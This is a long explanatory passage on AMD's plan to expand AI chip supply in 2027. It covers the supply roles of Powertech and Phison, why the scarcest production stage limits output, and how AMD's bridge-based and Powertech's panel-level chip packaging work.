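# Powertech and Phison in AMD's plan to supply more AI chips in 2027

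## What AMD, Powertech and Phison each make, and what limits AI chip supply

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs processors, including those that AI companies use to train and run their models. On 6 October 2026, its chief executive, Lisa Su, told reporters in Taipei that AMD would increase its supply again in 2027 (TechSpot, *AMD vows to massively increase AI chip supply in 2027*, 2026). She said demand still exceeded supply and that she planned to invest more in AMD's Taiwanese suppliers (Focus Taiwan, *AMD to expand Taiwan supply chain investment as chip demand grows*, 2026). Taiwanese press reports connected the plan with two local companies, Powertech Technology, which packages chips, and Phison Electronics, which designs the controllers inside solid-state drives. They work at different stages of production, and how much either can add to AMD's output depends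 on which stage limits supply most.

### The three companies

AMD started in Silicon Valley in 1969 and had about 31,000 employees at the end of 2025. It sells central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a computer's programs, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel and do most of the intensive computation in AI. Revenue grew 34 per cent in 2025 to $34.6 billion, including $16.6 billion from data-centre products, according to AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026), its amended annual report. AMD owns no wafer factories. It also gave up server manufacturing after buying the server company ZT Systems in March 2025, keeping the design staff and selling the manufacturing side to Sanmina in October for $2.4 billion in cash plus shares. However, AMD is a partner in two joint ventures with Tongfu Microelectronics that do most of its packaging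 and testing.

Two AMD products matter most for 2027. Venice is the code name of the sixth generation of EPYC, AMD's line of server CPUs. Helios is a complete AI system the size of a server rack. It holds 72 Instinct MI455X GPUs together with Venice processors and AMD's own networking chips, according to 蔡 (2026), in *蘇姿丰vs.黃仁勳 AI機櫃戰 台鏈受惠股*, an article from a Taiwanese financial weekly. AMD used to sell the chips and leave the design of the rack to server makers and their customers. Both products began shipping in the third quarter of 2026. (A similarly named rack, Helion, can consist entirely of Venice CPUs.)

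Powertech (PTI) packages and tests chips for other firms, a business known as outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT). It began in Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park in 1997, testing memory chips for Powerchip and Macronix, and memory is still its main business. TVBS's *Powertech* (2026), an admiring company profile, ranks it second among Taiwan's OSATs, with more than 18,000 workers. According to the profile, the American memory maker Micron reportedly sends Powertech most of its DRAM packaging and testing. Powertech's 2025 revenue was NT$74.9 billion (about $2.4 billion), with a gross margin of 17 per cent, according to Quartr's *Powertech Technology (6239) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). AMD's gross margin that year was 50 per cent. Powertech also packages logic chips, which compute rather than store data, but in April 2026 Han (2026), in *Taiwan OSAT Powertech lifts capex to US$1.6bn,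 targets AI packaging growth*, still introduced it as a memory packaging and testing provider.

Phison was founded in 2000 and is based in Zhunan, just south of Hsinchu. Its core product is the SSD controller, the chip that manages a solid-state drive. The controller determines where each piece of data is stored, corrects reading errors and spreads wear evenly across the memory. Phison designs the controllers and pays foundries to manufacture them. It has no memory factory and buys flash memory from the large memory makers. It sells controllers to other drive companies and finished drives under its own and other brands.

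### One processor, from wafer to rack

Making an MI455X starts with several wafers, which are discs of silicon, usually 30 centimetres across, on which a foundry builds up circuits layer by layer over months. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all of AMD's newest processors, including Venice, which uses its 2-nanometre process. AMD divides its large processors into smaller chips that work together inside one package. Su called this the company's second big bet, after the choice of TSMC, according to The Manila Times' *AMD ramping up Taiwan capacity as global CPU market tightens* (2026). A shortage of wafers stops every later stage of production, and AMD has no second source because it has concentrated its microprocessors and GPUs at 7 nanometres and below on TSMC's processes.

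The foundry or a specialist then tests every chip on the wafer and marks the faulty ones before packaging. This saves a little money when a package holds one chip, but it is essential when a package holds many, because one bad chip can ruin the whole assembly. If each chip in a twelve-chip package has a 99 per cent chance of working, about 89 per cent of packages come out good; at 95 per cent per chip, only 54 per cent do. A second round of tests follows packaging. Both rounds occupy expensive machines, and a processor must pass both before it can go to a customer. AMD's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025, lists Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), King Yuan Electronics and the two Tongfu ventures as the company's packaging and testing providers, but does not list Powertech.

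Packaging gives a chip its protective housing and its connections to the outside. An AI GPU is harder to package than an ordinary chip because its compute chips exchange data with each other and with the memory next to them over many thousands of separate wires, and the copper lines on a circuit board are too coarse for that. The usual solution is 2.5D packaging, in which the packaging company sets the chips side by side on a layer of very fine wiring that connects them. The method is called 2.5D because it falls between laying chips flat on a board and stacking them on top of each other. The wiring layer, called an interposer, is often a single piece of silicon large enough to sit under all the chips. Most leading AI accelerators use CoWoS, TSMC's family of 2.5D processes. AMD also has its own design, Elevated Fanout Bridge (EFB), which connects neighbouring chips with small silicon bridges.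 Powertech is preparing to build EFB on large rectangular panels.

When packaging capacity runs short, working GPU chips and finished memory sit in storage as separate parts. TVBS reported in February 2026 that Nvidia had most of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity and that several American AI chip companies had therefore gone to Powertech, but it gave no figures for either claim. AMD's reliance on more than one packaging company is better documented, because AMD (2026) named ASE, SPIL and Powertech as partners for EFB when it announced investments in Taiwan in May 2026.

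The packaged chips still need a substrate, the multilayer board at the bottom of the package. The contacts on the interposer are too close together for a circuit board, so the substrate connects them to more widely spaced ones. It also carries power up to the chips, which can't be connected to a server without it. AMD's substrate partners are the Taiwanese companies Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus. Large AI packages use more substrate area than ordinary processors, so a factory running at a constant rate can supply fewer of them. AMD says it can get substrates and interposers from only a limited number of suppliers.

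Original design manufacturers (ODMs), which build equipment that other companies sell or use, assemble the server last. They mount the processors on boards and add working memory, drives, networking, power and cooling. For Helios, AMD named Sanmina, Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec. Solid-state drives of the kind Phison sells are added at this stage, long after the GPU is complete. A cheap component can therefore delay a very expensive system, as 蔡 estimates the price of a Helios rack at $5 million to $5.5 million. The customer then needs a building and electricity for the rack. According to Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, an analyst on AMD's November 2026 earnings call asked whether customers would have the land and financing for the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD systems planned for 2027, and Su answered that AMD knew which data centres the GPUs were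 going to.

### Three products under the name of memory

DRAM is a computer's working memory. It stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh the charge many times a second, and all the data is lost when the power goes off. In servers, DRAM sits on modules that plug into the board near the CPU.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of thin DRAM chips stacked on top of each other and joined by vertical connections. The manufacturer delivers the stack to be mounted beside the GPU inside the package. The short distance and the very large number of connections let the GPU read data much faster than it could from modules on the board. 蔡 writes that Nvidia's competing Vera Rubin system has 288 gigabytes per GPU and that Helios has 50 per cent more, which gives Helios 432 gigabytes per GPU and about 31 terabytes per rack of 72 GPUs.

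NAND flash keeps its data without power by trapping charge in insulated cells. It is far slower than DRAM but costs much less per byte, which suits it to storage. Its cells wear out with repeated writing, so it needs a controller. Drives hold the model files, training data and records that a server loads into its working memory when needed.

HBM and NAND come from different production lines. HBM shares its early production steps with ordinary DRAM, so a memory maker that gives more wafers to HBM has fewer left for server and PC modules. NAND uses a different process, which stacks memory cells in hundreds of layers, and a NAND line cannot switch to HBM without new equipment. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make both, which is one reason reports group them as "memory supply". Accounts of the November earnings call also differ in how specific they are. Kovar reports that Su is working with suppliers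 to secure "memory", while *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, specifies HBM.

More Phison drives can help an ODM finish a server, but they do not increase the supply of HBM for GPUs. Powertech packages and tests DRAM and NAND, but it depends on memory makers for the chips.

### The smallest number sets the output

Suppose that in one quarter AMD's suppliers have wafers for 100 GPUs, packaging capacity for 70 and memory for 80. Every GPU needs all three, so AMD can ship 70:

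output = min(100, 70, 80) = 70

If TSMC supplies enough wafers for 150 GPUs, AMD still ships 70 and has chips for another 80 that nobody can package yet. If the packaging companies instead expand from 70 to 100, shipments rise by only 10, to 80, because memory becomes the limit. You can therefore tell little about the supply of finished products from one supplier's announcement of new capacity unless you also know the state of the other steps.

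Yield, the share of units started that work, lowers the figures further. A packaging line that starts 70 units at a 90 per cent yield delivers 63, and each failed unit may waste working processors and HBM. This matters for any supplier new to a process. AMD warns in its annual report that moving products to new manufacturers may cause delays, lower yields or poorer performance.

AMD has not published figures for its supply chain. At the time of its annual report in February 2026, it described an industry-wide memory shortage and rising memory prices. By November, Su was speaking of wafers, substrates, advanced packaging and memory together, and Kovar's account of the call does not rank them. AMD cannot fix shortages just by ordering more, because it has no long-term commitments from some of its manufacturers, buys many services by individual purchase order, and competes for the same production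 lines with rivals that a supplier may prefer to serve first. New lines take time because suppliers first have to secure land and buildings, as Su explained in May.

The shortage covers CPUs as well as GPUs. "I would say the CPU market is tight," Su said in Taipei in May 2026, after demand had risen well beyond what the industry had predicted a year earlier. She attributed the growth to inference, the running of trained models, and to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Agents call on other programs, search for data and schedule work, and the CPU does most of this. 蔡 reports her view that training systems used about eight GPUs per CPU and that inference will bring the ratio towards one to one. AMD sells both kinds of chip, so the forecast is not a disinterested one, but its sales are consistent with it. Its server revenue from cloud and enterprise customers more than doubled in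 the third quarter of 2026, and it told analysts in November to expect server revenue to double in 2027.

The Venice processor needs 2-nanometre wafers, a substrate and 2.5D packaging, but no HBM, because its working memory is ordinary DRAM on the server board. More HBM would therefore let AMD ship more GPUs but not more Venice processors. More EFB capacity could increase Venice output if the supply of wafers and substrates also grew enough. In AMD's May announcement, Powertech's chairman, DK Tsai, named Venice as the kind of processor that the panel-based packaging would support. DIGITIMES (2026) reported in August that Powertech was preparing for mass production by mid-2027, so AMD's additional Venice processors will have to be packaged on other lines in the first part of that year.

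## How AMD's bridge packaging works, and its use from 2021

AMD builds its largest processors from several small chips, or chiplets, so data that once stayed inside one chip has to cross the package. The main benefit is yield, because a flaw that would ruin a large chip ruins only one chiplet, and AMD can discard it and assemble the product from good ones. AMD's Swaminathan (2022), in *The next frontier*, also lists the drawbacks. Each chiplet needs its own test circuits, power management and interface, and an interface takes more space and energy than wires inside a chip. Denser wiring in the package reduces the space and energy the interfaces need.

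### Why neighbouring chips need dense wiring

Engineers can move more data between two chips by running each wire faster or by adding wires. Very fast wires need extra circuitry at both ends, which takes up chip area and uses power. AMD accepted this trade-off in its server CPUs from 2019, which had processor cores on some chiplets and memory and input/output (I/O) circuits on another, connected by fast serial links through the substrate. According to Swaminathan, this worked because a CPU's traffic is relatively modest.

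An AI GPU needs terabytes of data per second from its memory, which HBM supplies over many relatively slow wires. A stack of HBM2E, the generation AMD used in 2021, has 1,024 data wires. If they all leave the stack along one 10-millimetre edge, the package needs about 100 data wires per millimetre, plus ground and control lines. Whether they fit depends on the wiring's pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires.

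| Wiring | Typical pitch | Wires per millimetre in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Organic substrate | 21–30 µm | under 50 |
| RDL | 4–20 µm | up to about 250 |
| Silicon interposer or bridge | 1–1.6 µm | 500–1,000 |

A substrate would need more than two layers to carry the data wires of a single HBM stack, while silicon can carry them in one layer with room to spare. The substrate figures come from a NASA review of 2.5D packaging for use in space. SPIL's engineers gave the RDL range in the trade magazine Chip Scale Review (2021), and the wire counts for RDL and silicon come from a talk by AMD's Dhavaleswarapu (2024), *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures*.

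The spacing of the contacts under the chips also limits the number of connections. *HexaMesh* (2022), a paper on arranging chiplets, gives a spacing of 150 to 200 micrometres for solder bumps on a substrate and 30 to 60 micrometres for microbumps on a silicon interposer. A square millimetre holds about 44 contacts at a spacing of 150 micrometres and 625 at 40 micrometres.

Designers do not always use the finest wires that silicon allows. *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) describes Hedwig, a research processor's interposer. Its wires to the HBM2E stacks have a pitch of 4.1 micrometres, with ground shields in the layers between them. The best RDL can match that pitch. AMD has shipped products that use RDL with no silicon underneath, including the Navi 31 graphics chip and the Ryzen AI Max laptop processor. Silicon is worth its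 extra cost when a product needs more wires along the edge of a chip than RDL can fit.

### Building an EFB package

EFB uses silicon only where two chips meet. The rest of the wiring layer is mould compound, a hard epoxy, with copper posts running through it and RDL on its surfaces. SPIL, which calls its version a fan-out embedded bridge, gives the most detailed account of how to make such a package. Its account is a good guide to AMD's version because *Disruptive Event*, TechInsights' teardown of the AMD Instinct MI210 accelerator, identified SPIL as the source of the bridge technology inside.

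1. The factory starts with a round glass carrier and forms the first RDL layer on it. The carrier keeps the thin layers flat while work continues.
2. It plates copper posts upwards from this layer, using lithography to set their positions.
3. A machine bonds the bridges onto the RDL between the posts. Each bridge is a thin piece of silicon with fine wiring and no transistors.
4. The factory covers the posts and bridges with mould compound and grinds the surface down until the copper shows.
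5. It builds more RDL on the flat surface, with small pads for the chips.
6. It solders the processors and HBM stacks to the pads and fills the gaps beneath them with resin. A second layer of mould compound covers everything, and the factory grinds it back to expose the tops of the chips.
7. A laser releases the glass carrier. The factory plates solder bumps on the underside, cuts the assembly into modules and attaches each module to an organic substrate with conventional equipment.

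In the finished package, a signal from the processor to its memory goes down through a microbump and the RDL, sideways through the bridge for a few millimetres, and up again. Power and signals for the rest of the server go down through the copper posts to the substrate. SPIL's layouts range from three chips and one bridge to 19 chips and nine bridges.

AMD calls EFB a "die last" process because the expensive chips go on after the wiring is complete. A factory can therefore inspect the wiring and reject a bad site before attaching a processor and several HBM stacks to it.

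### What "elevated" refers to

Intel introduced the best-known bridge package, the Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB), and began making the first batches of a larger version in late 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026). In EMIB, the bridge lies inside the substrate. According to SemiAccurate's *AMD outs Milan-X, MI200, and bridges* (2021), the manufacturer lays down some of the substrate's layers, cuts a cavity in them with a laser, places the bridge inside and builds the remaining layers around it.

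AMD moved the bridge from inside the substrate to above it, among the copper pillars, which is why it is called "elevated". AMD thins the bridge so that the processor is hardly any higher than before. Swaminathan says AMD made the change because the substrate then needs neither a cavity nor microbumps, and because the factory can define the whole module by lithography, which places the parts more accurately. He gives no measurements of the improvement. According to 3D InCites, AMD also said at a 2021 conference that EFB works with standard substrates and assembly methods.

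A substrate maker therefore does not have to learn to embed silicon before it can supply AMD, and the difficult work moves to the packaging company. ASE, SPIL or Powertech can build the module without Intel's substrate process, but each has to master bridge placement, moulding and fine redistribution layers.

### Bridges compared with a full interposer

A full interposer extends under every chip in the module, so power and outside signals have to pass through it. To make paths for them, the manufacturer drills thousands of holes in the silicon and fills them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), add electrical resistance and manufacturing steps. A basic bridge needs no TSVs because copper posts beside it carry the power and outside signals.

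The difference in silicon is large. Take a module of 50 by 60 millimetres with two processors and eight HBM stacks. A full interposer needs 3,000 square millimetres. Suppose instead that each HBM stack has a bridge of 3 by 10 millimetres and that one bridge of 3 by 18 millimetres connects the processors, a size that Intel has tested according to SemiAnalysis. The bridges need:

8 × (3 × 10) + (3 × 18) = 294 square millimetres

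Using bridges instead of an interposer saves 2,706 square millimetres per module, or 90 per cent. A 30-centimetre wafer can hold about 16 of the interposers, or enough bridges for roughly 200 modules. Defects would widen the gap, since a flaw spoils a whole interposer but only one small bridge.

The cost saving is smaller, because both interposers and bridges use old, relatively cheap processes. *Fan-out embedded bridge packaging for cost-effective chiplet integration* (Chung, Liu and Li, 2021) reports that SPIL made its test bridges with 65-nanometre technology. Using fewer interposers would therefore not free any of the 2-nanometre wafers that Venice needs. The bridge package also adds posts, moulding and grinding. Still, *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) reports that companies are developing their own bridges because bridges cost less than an interposer.

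The module still measures 50 by 60 millimetres, so a round glass carrier of the same diameter as the wafer holds about 16 modules, the same as the number of interposers on a wafer. Powertech's larger rectangular panels are meant to hold more modules.

A full interposer is harder to enlarge. A lithography machine can pattern an area of at most about 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, in one exposure. The interposer in the example needs several exposures, with wires that line up at the seams, while each bridge needs only one. Large interposers also bend severely during assembly, according to Chip Scale Review (2020).

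Chips are easier to align on an interposer than on bridges. Lithography fixes all the interposer's contacts on one piece of silicon, so they keep their positions relative to each other. A chip that touches several bridges has to line up with all of them, and each bridge can be slightly out of place in its own direction. The same article in Chip Scale Review gave this as a reason to doubt that other companies would widely adopt bridges.

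For bandwidth, Dhavaleswarapu gives the same figure for a silicon bridge and a silicon interposer, 500 to 1,000 wires per millimetre. He puts energy use at 0.2 to 0.3 picojoules per bit for EFB and about 0.3 for an interposer. At 3.2 terabytes per second, the memory bandwidth of AMD's 2021 accelerator, they differ by less than 3 watts. However, a bridge suits only chips that sit close together. *PlaceIT* (2025), another paper on chiplet layout, limits its links to about 2 to 4 millimetres, depending on the data rate and other factors. Hedwig's links between processors, on a full interposer, are 8.8 millimetres long.

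CoWoS-L, a version of TSMC's CoWoS, is much closer to EFB. It also replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges in mould compound, combined with RDL. Chip Scale Review (2023) gives a minimum wire pitch of 0.4 micrometres for CoWoS-L's bridges, finer than the pitch SPIL reported in 2021, and describes a later SPIL package as "very similar" in structure. The two designs therefore have most of the same silicon savings and the same alignment problem. The more important difference for AMD's supply is that CoWoS-L comes from TSMC, while several packaging companies can offer EFB.

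### From the MI200 to Venice

AMD first used 2.5D packaging in 2015, when it put HBM and its Fiji graphics chip on a silicon interposer. It introduced EFB in November 2021 with the Instinct MI200 accelerators. The largest models had two processor chips with a total of 58 billion transistors, and eight HBM2E stacks holding 128 gigabytes. The links between the two processors carried 400 gigabytes per second, according to 3D InCites. The memory delivered eight times as much, 3.2 terabytes per second, so it was the main reason for the dense wiring.

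AMD's launch material, reproduced in Wccftech's *AMD Provides First Look At Aldebaran “CDNA 2” Instinct MI200 Series*, listed a 2.7-fold rise in memory bandwidth as a benefit of the packaging. The rise came from the memory itself, because the MI200 had twice as many stacks as its predecessor and each was about a third faster. The predecessor used a silicon interposer, and EFB allowed AMD to connect the extra stacks without a larger interposer.

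Swaminathan wrote in 2022 that AMD had supplied tens of thousands of these packages for Frontier, a US supercomputer. This is the best public evidence that the design works outside a laboratory. It is weaker evidence for Venice, because server CPUs sell in far larger numbers than one supercomputer needs.

For the MI300 series in 2023, AMD went back to a full interposer. It placed four I/O chips side by side, bonded the compute chips directly on top of them, and surrounded them with eight stacks of HBM3. AMD calls this combination of stacking and an interposer "3.5D". Dhavaleswarapu says AMD generally chooses a package for each product by performance, power, area and cost, but he gives no specific reason for dropping the bridges. The layout suggests that the difficulty of alignment was one reason. The four I/O chips meet along four edges and have eight more connections to memory, so a bridge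 version would have had about twelve dense connections to align under chips that already carried other chips.

AMD said in late 2025 that Venice would have 2.5D packaging, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD EPYC Venice 2026 with 1.3x Thread Density and 1.7x Performance*. When AMD showed the processor in January 2026, Chips and Cheese's *CES 2026* (2026) reported that the wires between the chiplets no longer appeared to run through the organic substrate, as they had in EPYC processors since 2019. The packaging looked more like that of the MI200 series' MI250X or the Ryzen AI Max. In May 2026, AMD named EFB as the packaging technology for Venice.

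The largest Venice processor has ten chiplets, eight with 32 cores each and two for I/O, according to xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* (2026). AMD says it uses EFB for higher bandwidth between the chips and better power efficiency. The efficiency claim makes most sense as a comparison with the serial links of earlier EPYC processors, since an interposer uses about the same energy per bit as EFB.

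Venice's memory connections suggest why the old method was no longer enough, although AMD has not set out this calculation. In a white paper on the processor, AMD (2026) lists 16 memory channels at up to 12,800 million transfers per second. Each transfer carries 8 bytes:

16 × 12,800 million × 8 bytes ≈ 1.64 terabytes per second

This is 2.7 times the previous generation's figure and half that of the MI200, for which AMD developed EFB. The data enters through the I/O chips and has to reach the cores on the other eight chips, so traffic between chips is now substantial, at least in the top CPUs.

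The chips also cover a lot of area. Chips and Cheese measured each of the eight compute chiplets at about 165 square millimetres, or 1,320 in total. An interposer under them would need more than one exposure even without the I/O chips. Bridges avoid this, which may have been one reason to use them.

DIGITIMES reported in May 2026 that observers saw another motive for the EFB programme, a push for an alternative to CoWoS. AMD did not give that reason in its announcement, and Su said the same week that she was satisfied with TSMC's CoWoS supply, according to DIGITIMES's *Lisa Su's Taiwan Trip* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, because if AMD packages its CPUs at other companies, they do not compete with its GPUs for CoWoS capacity, whether or not that capacity is short today.

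### Placement, heat and bending

The small bridges have to stay where the machine puts them. *Fan-Out Embedded Bridge with TSV*, a 2024 paper by SPIL engineers Lin, Ho and Wang, compared copper and solder joints for connecting the underside of a bridge to the bumps below it. With copper joints, the bridges shifted, so the contacts did not fully overlap and the joint was likely to crack. The team tried larger contacts to allow for the movement. It concluded that solder joints were easier to make and less risky. A package with solder joints passed 3,000 cycles of heating and cooling.

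AMD's 2.5D packages have contacts 35 to 45 micrometres apart, and Intel is testing 25 micrometres for EMIB. SemiAnalysis warns that below that spacing, each bump contains so little solder that short circuits and open joints become much more likely. Placement and assembly yield then limit the package before the number of wires in the bridge does. EFB also relies on small bumps, so it would probably meet the same limit.

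Bridges also make it harder to deliver power. A basic bridge blocks the direct route from the substrate to the part of the processor above it, so the current has to go around through the posts. SPIL's 2024 design puts TSVs through the bridge to give the current a shorter path. Making the TSVs adds back some of the manufacturing work that bridges were supposed to remove, though on much smaller pieces of silicon. The team also embedded small components that steady the voltage, which reduced electrical noise by up to 40 per cent. These components worked better next to the bridges, directly under the processor, than beside the processor.

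Heat affects the whole structure because its materials expand by different amounts. Silicon grows by about 3 parts per million for each degree, and an organic substrate by about 15. If a factory heats a 50-millimetre strip of each by 200 degrees to melt solder, the substrate grows about 0.12 millimetres more than the silicon. When the assembly cools, this difference leaves stress in the joints or bends the package, which is called warpage.

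In SPIL's early tests, Chung and colleagues found that a module with one processor and four HBM stacks had half the residual stress of a package with a full interposer, and about the same warpage once the module was on its substrate. The bridges also reduced a problem in packages that rely on RDL alone, where stress between the chips can break the thin copper lines as modules grow. The module survived 1,200 cycles between −40 and 125 degrees, then 3,000 cycles in a tougher test, according to the results in Chip Scale Review. These figures come from SPIL, which sells the process, and the module measured only 1,250 square millimetres.

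By 2024 SPIL was working with modules of about 3,000 square millimetres, and warpage had become one of its main problems. The warpage increased with the size of the processor, and again when the team added components to steady the voltage. Many packaging trials use plain silicon in place of costly HBM, but at high temperature a module with plain silicon curved in the opposite direction from one with real memory. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend testing with real HBM, although this makes the process more expensive to develop.

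Thermal compression bonding is a remedy for warpage during the final attachment of the module to the substrate. In the conventional method, a machine places the module on the substrate and an oven melts all the solder, while the module is free to bend. With thermal compression bonding, the machine presses the module down as it heats the joints and controls the height of the gap between the module and the substrate. SPIL found that this worked on large modules despite their warpage and took about as long as the conventional method.

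## How panel-level packaging works, and Powertech's work on it before 2026

SPIL's round glass carriers fit equipment designed for wafers. The rectangular panels that Powertech plans to use for AMD hold more modules but need different equipment. Engineers call this method fan-out panel-level packaging (FOPLP). "Fan-out" refers to the RDL, which extends beyond the chip's edges, making room for more contacts than would fit under the chip. In *FOPLP as a solution for heterogeneous integration*, Hsu (2020) credits TSMC with making the wafer version famous by using it for the iPhone 7's processor. Hsu is a senior director at Powertech, so his article is partly a sales pitch, but he also describes the difficulties of using panels.

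### From carrier to finished package

A panel starts as a carrier, a stiff sheet of glass or metal with a temporary adhesive on top. In one version of the process, a machine takes tested chips from a cut wafer and sets them face up on the adhesive, leaving gaps for the wiring to spread into. The factory covers the chips with mould compound, presses it into an even layer and hardens it with heat. It then grinds the surface until the chips' copper contacts show. A factory that places the chips face down can skip the grinding.

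The factory builds the RDL one layer at a time, repeating the same steps for each. It coats the panel with an insulating polymer and opens small holes above the contacts. It adds a very thin film of copper, then a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine projects the wiring pattern onto the resist, and a developer washes out the parts where the copper should go. The panel then enters a copper solution, where an electric current deposits metal in the open channels. Finally, the factory strips the remaining resist and etches away the thin film between the wires.

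A laser or heat then releases the carrier. Machines attach solder balls to the outer contacts and cut the panel into separate packages. Because the panel is rectangular, the factory can also divide it into smaller panels partway through and handle them like the strips used for ordinary packages, according to Hsu.

### Why expensive chips go on last

Engineers call this order chip-first. It costs the least, but every chip is already inside the panel when the factory starts the wiring. In the chip-last order, which AMD's EFB follows, the factory builds and tests the RDL on the carrier before attaching any chips.

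If a panel has room for 36 modules and the wiring fails at four of them, the factory loses four complete sets of processors and HBM with chip-first. With chip-last, it leaves those sites empty and uses only 32 sets. This saves very little when a chip costs a few cents, but a great deal when it is an AI GPU. Chip-last does not prevent all losses, because chips can still be damaged during bonding, moulding and the removal of the carrier.

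Chip-last also exposes the chips to less heat. *Finite element analysis of warpage and debonding behavior in RDL-first and molding-first* (Hu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) models a process in which the insulating layers of the RDL form at 230 degrees Celsius. Chips already in the panel would go through that heat once per layer. The solder joints also hold each chip in place during moulding better than adhesive does.

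By 2020 Powertech had a product name for each order of work, and Hsu matched them to different chips:

| Order of work | Powertech's name | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-first, face down | BF²O | Smaller chips with wires at least 10 µm wide |
| Chip-first, face up | CHIEFS | Larger chips |
| Chip-last | CLIP | Processors for networking, AI and high-performance computing |
| Chip in the middle | PiFO | Phone processors |

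Powertech now calls its AI packaging PiFO, but the design has changed. In 2020, PiFO placed a phone's processor between two RDLs and joined them with tall copper pillars. Hsu described a package with a silicon bridge in the middle as a natural extension of that design. By August 2026, according to TrendForce's *Powertech Bets NT$70B on World’s First Panel-Level AI Chip Packaging in 2027* (2026), PiFO used silicon bridges to connect processors with HBM. If the processors go on last, as they do in EFB, a cheap bridge is the only silicon at risk while the factory builds the upper RDL.

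### How many modules fit on a panel

Powertech's panel measures 510 by 515 millimetres. Its area is about 262,700 square millimetres, compared with 70,700 for a 300-millimetre wafer, so it is 3.7 times as large. The gain in finished modules can be greater because squares waste the edge of a circle. Take a module of 80 by 80 millimetres. The panel holds six rows of six. The wafer holds a middle row of three, with a row of two on either side:

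panel: 6 × 6 = 36

wafer: 2 + 3 + 2 = 7

The panel therefore holds 5.1 times as many. Hsu gives a range of three to five times, depending on package size, so this example is at the favourable end. For 10 by 10 millimetre chips, which fill a circle quite well, the panel holds about four times as many as the wafer.

An 80-millimetre module is also larger than Powertech's announced limit. TVBS reported in February 2026 that the company was installing equipment for packages of up to five times the area of one lithography exposure, or about 4,290 square millimetres. A square module of that area is about 65 millimetres on each side. The panel holds 49 of them and a wafer at most 12, again a ratio of about four. TrendForce's range for PiFO, 45 to 90 units per panel, is consistent with modules of roughly this size and smaller.

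Other companies have chosen different panel sizes. TrendForce listed the main ones in September 2025, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times. The last two columns below show the 80-millimetre example worked out for each size.

| Carrier | Area relative to wafer | 80 mm modules | Area used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm wafer | 1 | 7 | 63% |
| 310 × 310 mm (TSMC) | 1.4 | 9 | 60% |
| 510 × 515 mm (Powertech) | 3.7 | 36 | 88% |
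| 600 × 600 mm (ASE) | 5.1 | 49 | 87% |
| 700 × 700 mm (Innolux) | 6.9 | 64 | 84% |

A panel can be less efficient than a wafer. Three 80-millimetre modules leave 70 millimetres of TSMC's 310-millimetre panel unused in each direction, so the panel wastes more area than the wafer in this example. The ranking depends on the size of the module. Panels also need a border for handling and space for the saw. Powertech's panel holds 80 of the 50-by-60-millimetre modules from the bridge example without a border, but only 72 with a 10-millimetre border.

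These ratios overstate the cost advantage. Plating and moulding treat the whole panel at once, so their cost per module falls as the panel grows. But placing chips takes the same time per module whatever the panel's size, because a machine sets them down one or a few at a time. TVBS puts PiFO's production costs about 30 per cent below those of CoWoS-L but gives no breakdown, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the panel.

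### The lack of a standard size

Wafer factories around the world can buy the same machines because they all use the same wafers, but panel factories cannot because their panels differ in size. SEMI, the industry association that sets equipment standards, has described these differences as the problem that held the technology back. Its standard for panels narrowed the choice to 510 by 515 and 600 by 600 millimetres, but Hsu wrote in 2020 that the industry still had to agree on one. According to Powertech's entry in the Taiwan Corporate Sustainability Awards, the company's format became a SEMI standard in 2019.

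Powertech had to adapt machines designed for wafers, displays or circuit boards. Where no suitable machine existed, it designed its own, including the automated vehicles and overhead transport that carry panels between steps. This experience gives the company a head start but also ties it to its own panel size. TSMC has since chosen 310-millimetre panels, and ASE has launched a line for panels of the same size, according to LaPedus in *ASE Launches Panel-Level Packaging Line*. In June 2026, DIGITIMES reported that the equipment maker Manz had delivered its first plating machine for 310-millimetre panels.

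The mismatch makes it harder for AMD to switch suppliers, because AMD could not simply move a process from Powertech's panels to ASE's. ASE's line would have different machines and its panels would bend differently, so AMD would probably have to qualify the product again.

### Warpage grows with the panel

Panels warp for the same reason as single modules, and the epoxy adds to the stress by shrinking as it hardens. At the same curvature, the height of the bend grows with the square of the length. Powertech's panel measures 725 millimetres from corner to corner, 2.4 times the diameter of a wafer, so its corners would rise 5.8 times as far as a wafer's edge.

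Hu's team studied panels 600 to 700 millimetres on a side. They measured a bend of 0.46 millimetres along the diagonal of a panel with several layers of wiring on a glass carrier. The team then simulated different carriers. The bend was 0.43 to 0.45 millimetres with different kinds of glass, 0.25 to 0.27 with steel and 0.17 with a stiff ceramic.

For chip-first panels, the simulated bend after carrier removal was far larger, at 9 to 16 millimetres with a ceramic or steel carrier and about 30 millimetres with a glass one. Until then, the carrier had held the panel flat against its internal stress. The chip-last model left out moulding and carrier removal, which chip-last panels also have to go through, so the results can't be used to conclude that chip-last panels are 20 or more times flatter.

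A panel can bend into more than one shape. Huang, Su and Chiang (2026), in *A Mode-Aware Hybrid Machine-Learning Framework for Full-Field Warpage Prediction*, simulated chip-first panels of 320 by 320 millimetres with different chip sizes, spacings and layer thicknesses. About 37 per cent of the designs bent like a bowl, with all four corners moving the same way, and the rest like a saddle. A factory that can control warpage in one product may therefore have to adjust its process for the next.

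Factories limit warpage by choosing a stiff carrier that expands at a suitable rate. They also use rollers to guide the panel and vacuum plates to pull it flat during each step. According to a TVBS profile, Powertech had solved its warpage problem by February 2026. The profile gives no measurements, and a method that works for one module may not work for a larger one with more HBM.

### Chips that move during moulding

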